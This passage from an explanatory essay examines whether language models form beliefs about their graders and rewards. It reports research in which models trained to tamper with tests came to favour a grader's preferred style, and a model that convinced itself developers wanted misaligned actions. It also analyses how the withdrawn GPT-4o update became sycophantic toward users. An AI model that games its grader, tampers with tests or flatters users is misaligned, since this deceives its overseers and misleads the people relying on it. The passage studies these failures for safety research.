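This comes closer to a choice between channels than any of the training experiments, because both channels are relevant to the same answer. But the model received no reward during the task, so it had no way to check its interpretation. It could also have taken the hint as evidence of what the developers wanted. A comment in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes the model doing this in other tests, where it often convinced itself that the developers really wanted the misaligned action. In the discussion of the toy environment, one of the researchers said of the model's motive that "we can't tell what it is".

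Højmark and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they planted beliefs about graders in o3. In early trials, they told a model about only one authority's preferences, and it assumed that other authorities shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain programming style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. A model that adopts the grader's preferred style might similarly be using the grader's preferences as evidence of what users want, so the researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with another authority's.

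They applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until the models learned to tamper with the tests. They measured how much more often a model used a style when the grader favoured that style than when the grader opposed it. Averaged across the grader's pairings with other authorities, this gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to tamper. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The planted documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader from the training than how to tamper.

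This is the best evidence so far that a language model's choice can depend on a belief about its reward. But the models chose between the grader and another authority, not between the grader's judgement and the reward number. They also acquired their beliefs from documents rather than discovering them on their own. The evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks, and the growth during training comes from a single run of o3.

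There are signs of the same thing inside models that don't write about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from those that were hard to cheat on. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Richens and colleagues' theorem left open whether a capable agent's world-model also covers the origin of its reward, but Claude Fable 5's apparently does to some extent.

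### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's unusually detailed published account of the causes shows how several channels can fail together in real training.

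The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

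An invented example shows how a new signal can change what training encourages even if the old one stays as accurate as before. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9:

| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
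| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Once the weight passes about 0.29, training favours flattery. The two signals rank the answers differently, and a person who saw both might ask why. But the update uses only the weighted total, so this difference can't affect the model. However capable it is, a model trained this way can't learn that users' ratings are unreliable on questions where flattery is tempting.

The company also ran automated tests of the model's behaviour. These generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. But the trial and the new reward both relied on users' immediate reactions, so a taste for flattery would have raised both, and their agreement was less reassuring than it appeared.

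Some of OpenAI's expert testers, drawing on long experience of how the model was supposed to behave, said that it felt slightly off. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the internal hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that, after the release, users complained that the model was obsequious.

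Some people noticed the error before the release, and many more noticed it afterward. Users' quick ratings had helped cause the problem that their considered complaints helped expose. A rule that gave users a single trust weight would have treated both kinds of feedback as equally reliable.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o weighed one interpretation of its reward against another. Its flattery fits an interpretation in which the goal is users' immediate approval, but training that rewarded flattery would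 have produced it even if the model never interpreted its reward.
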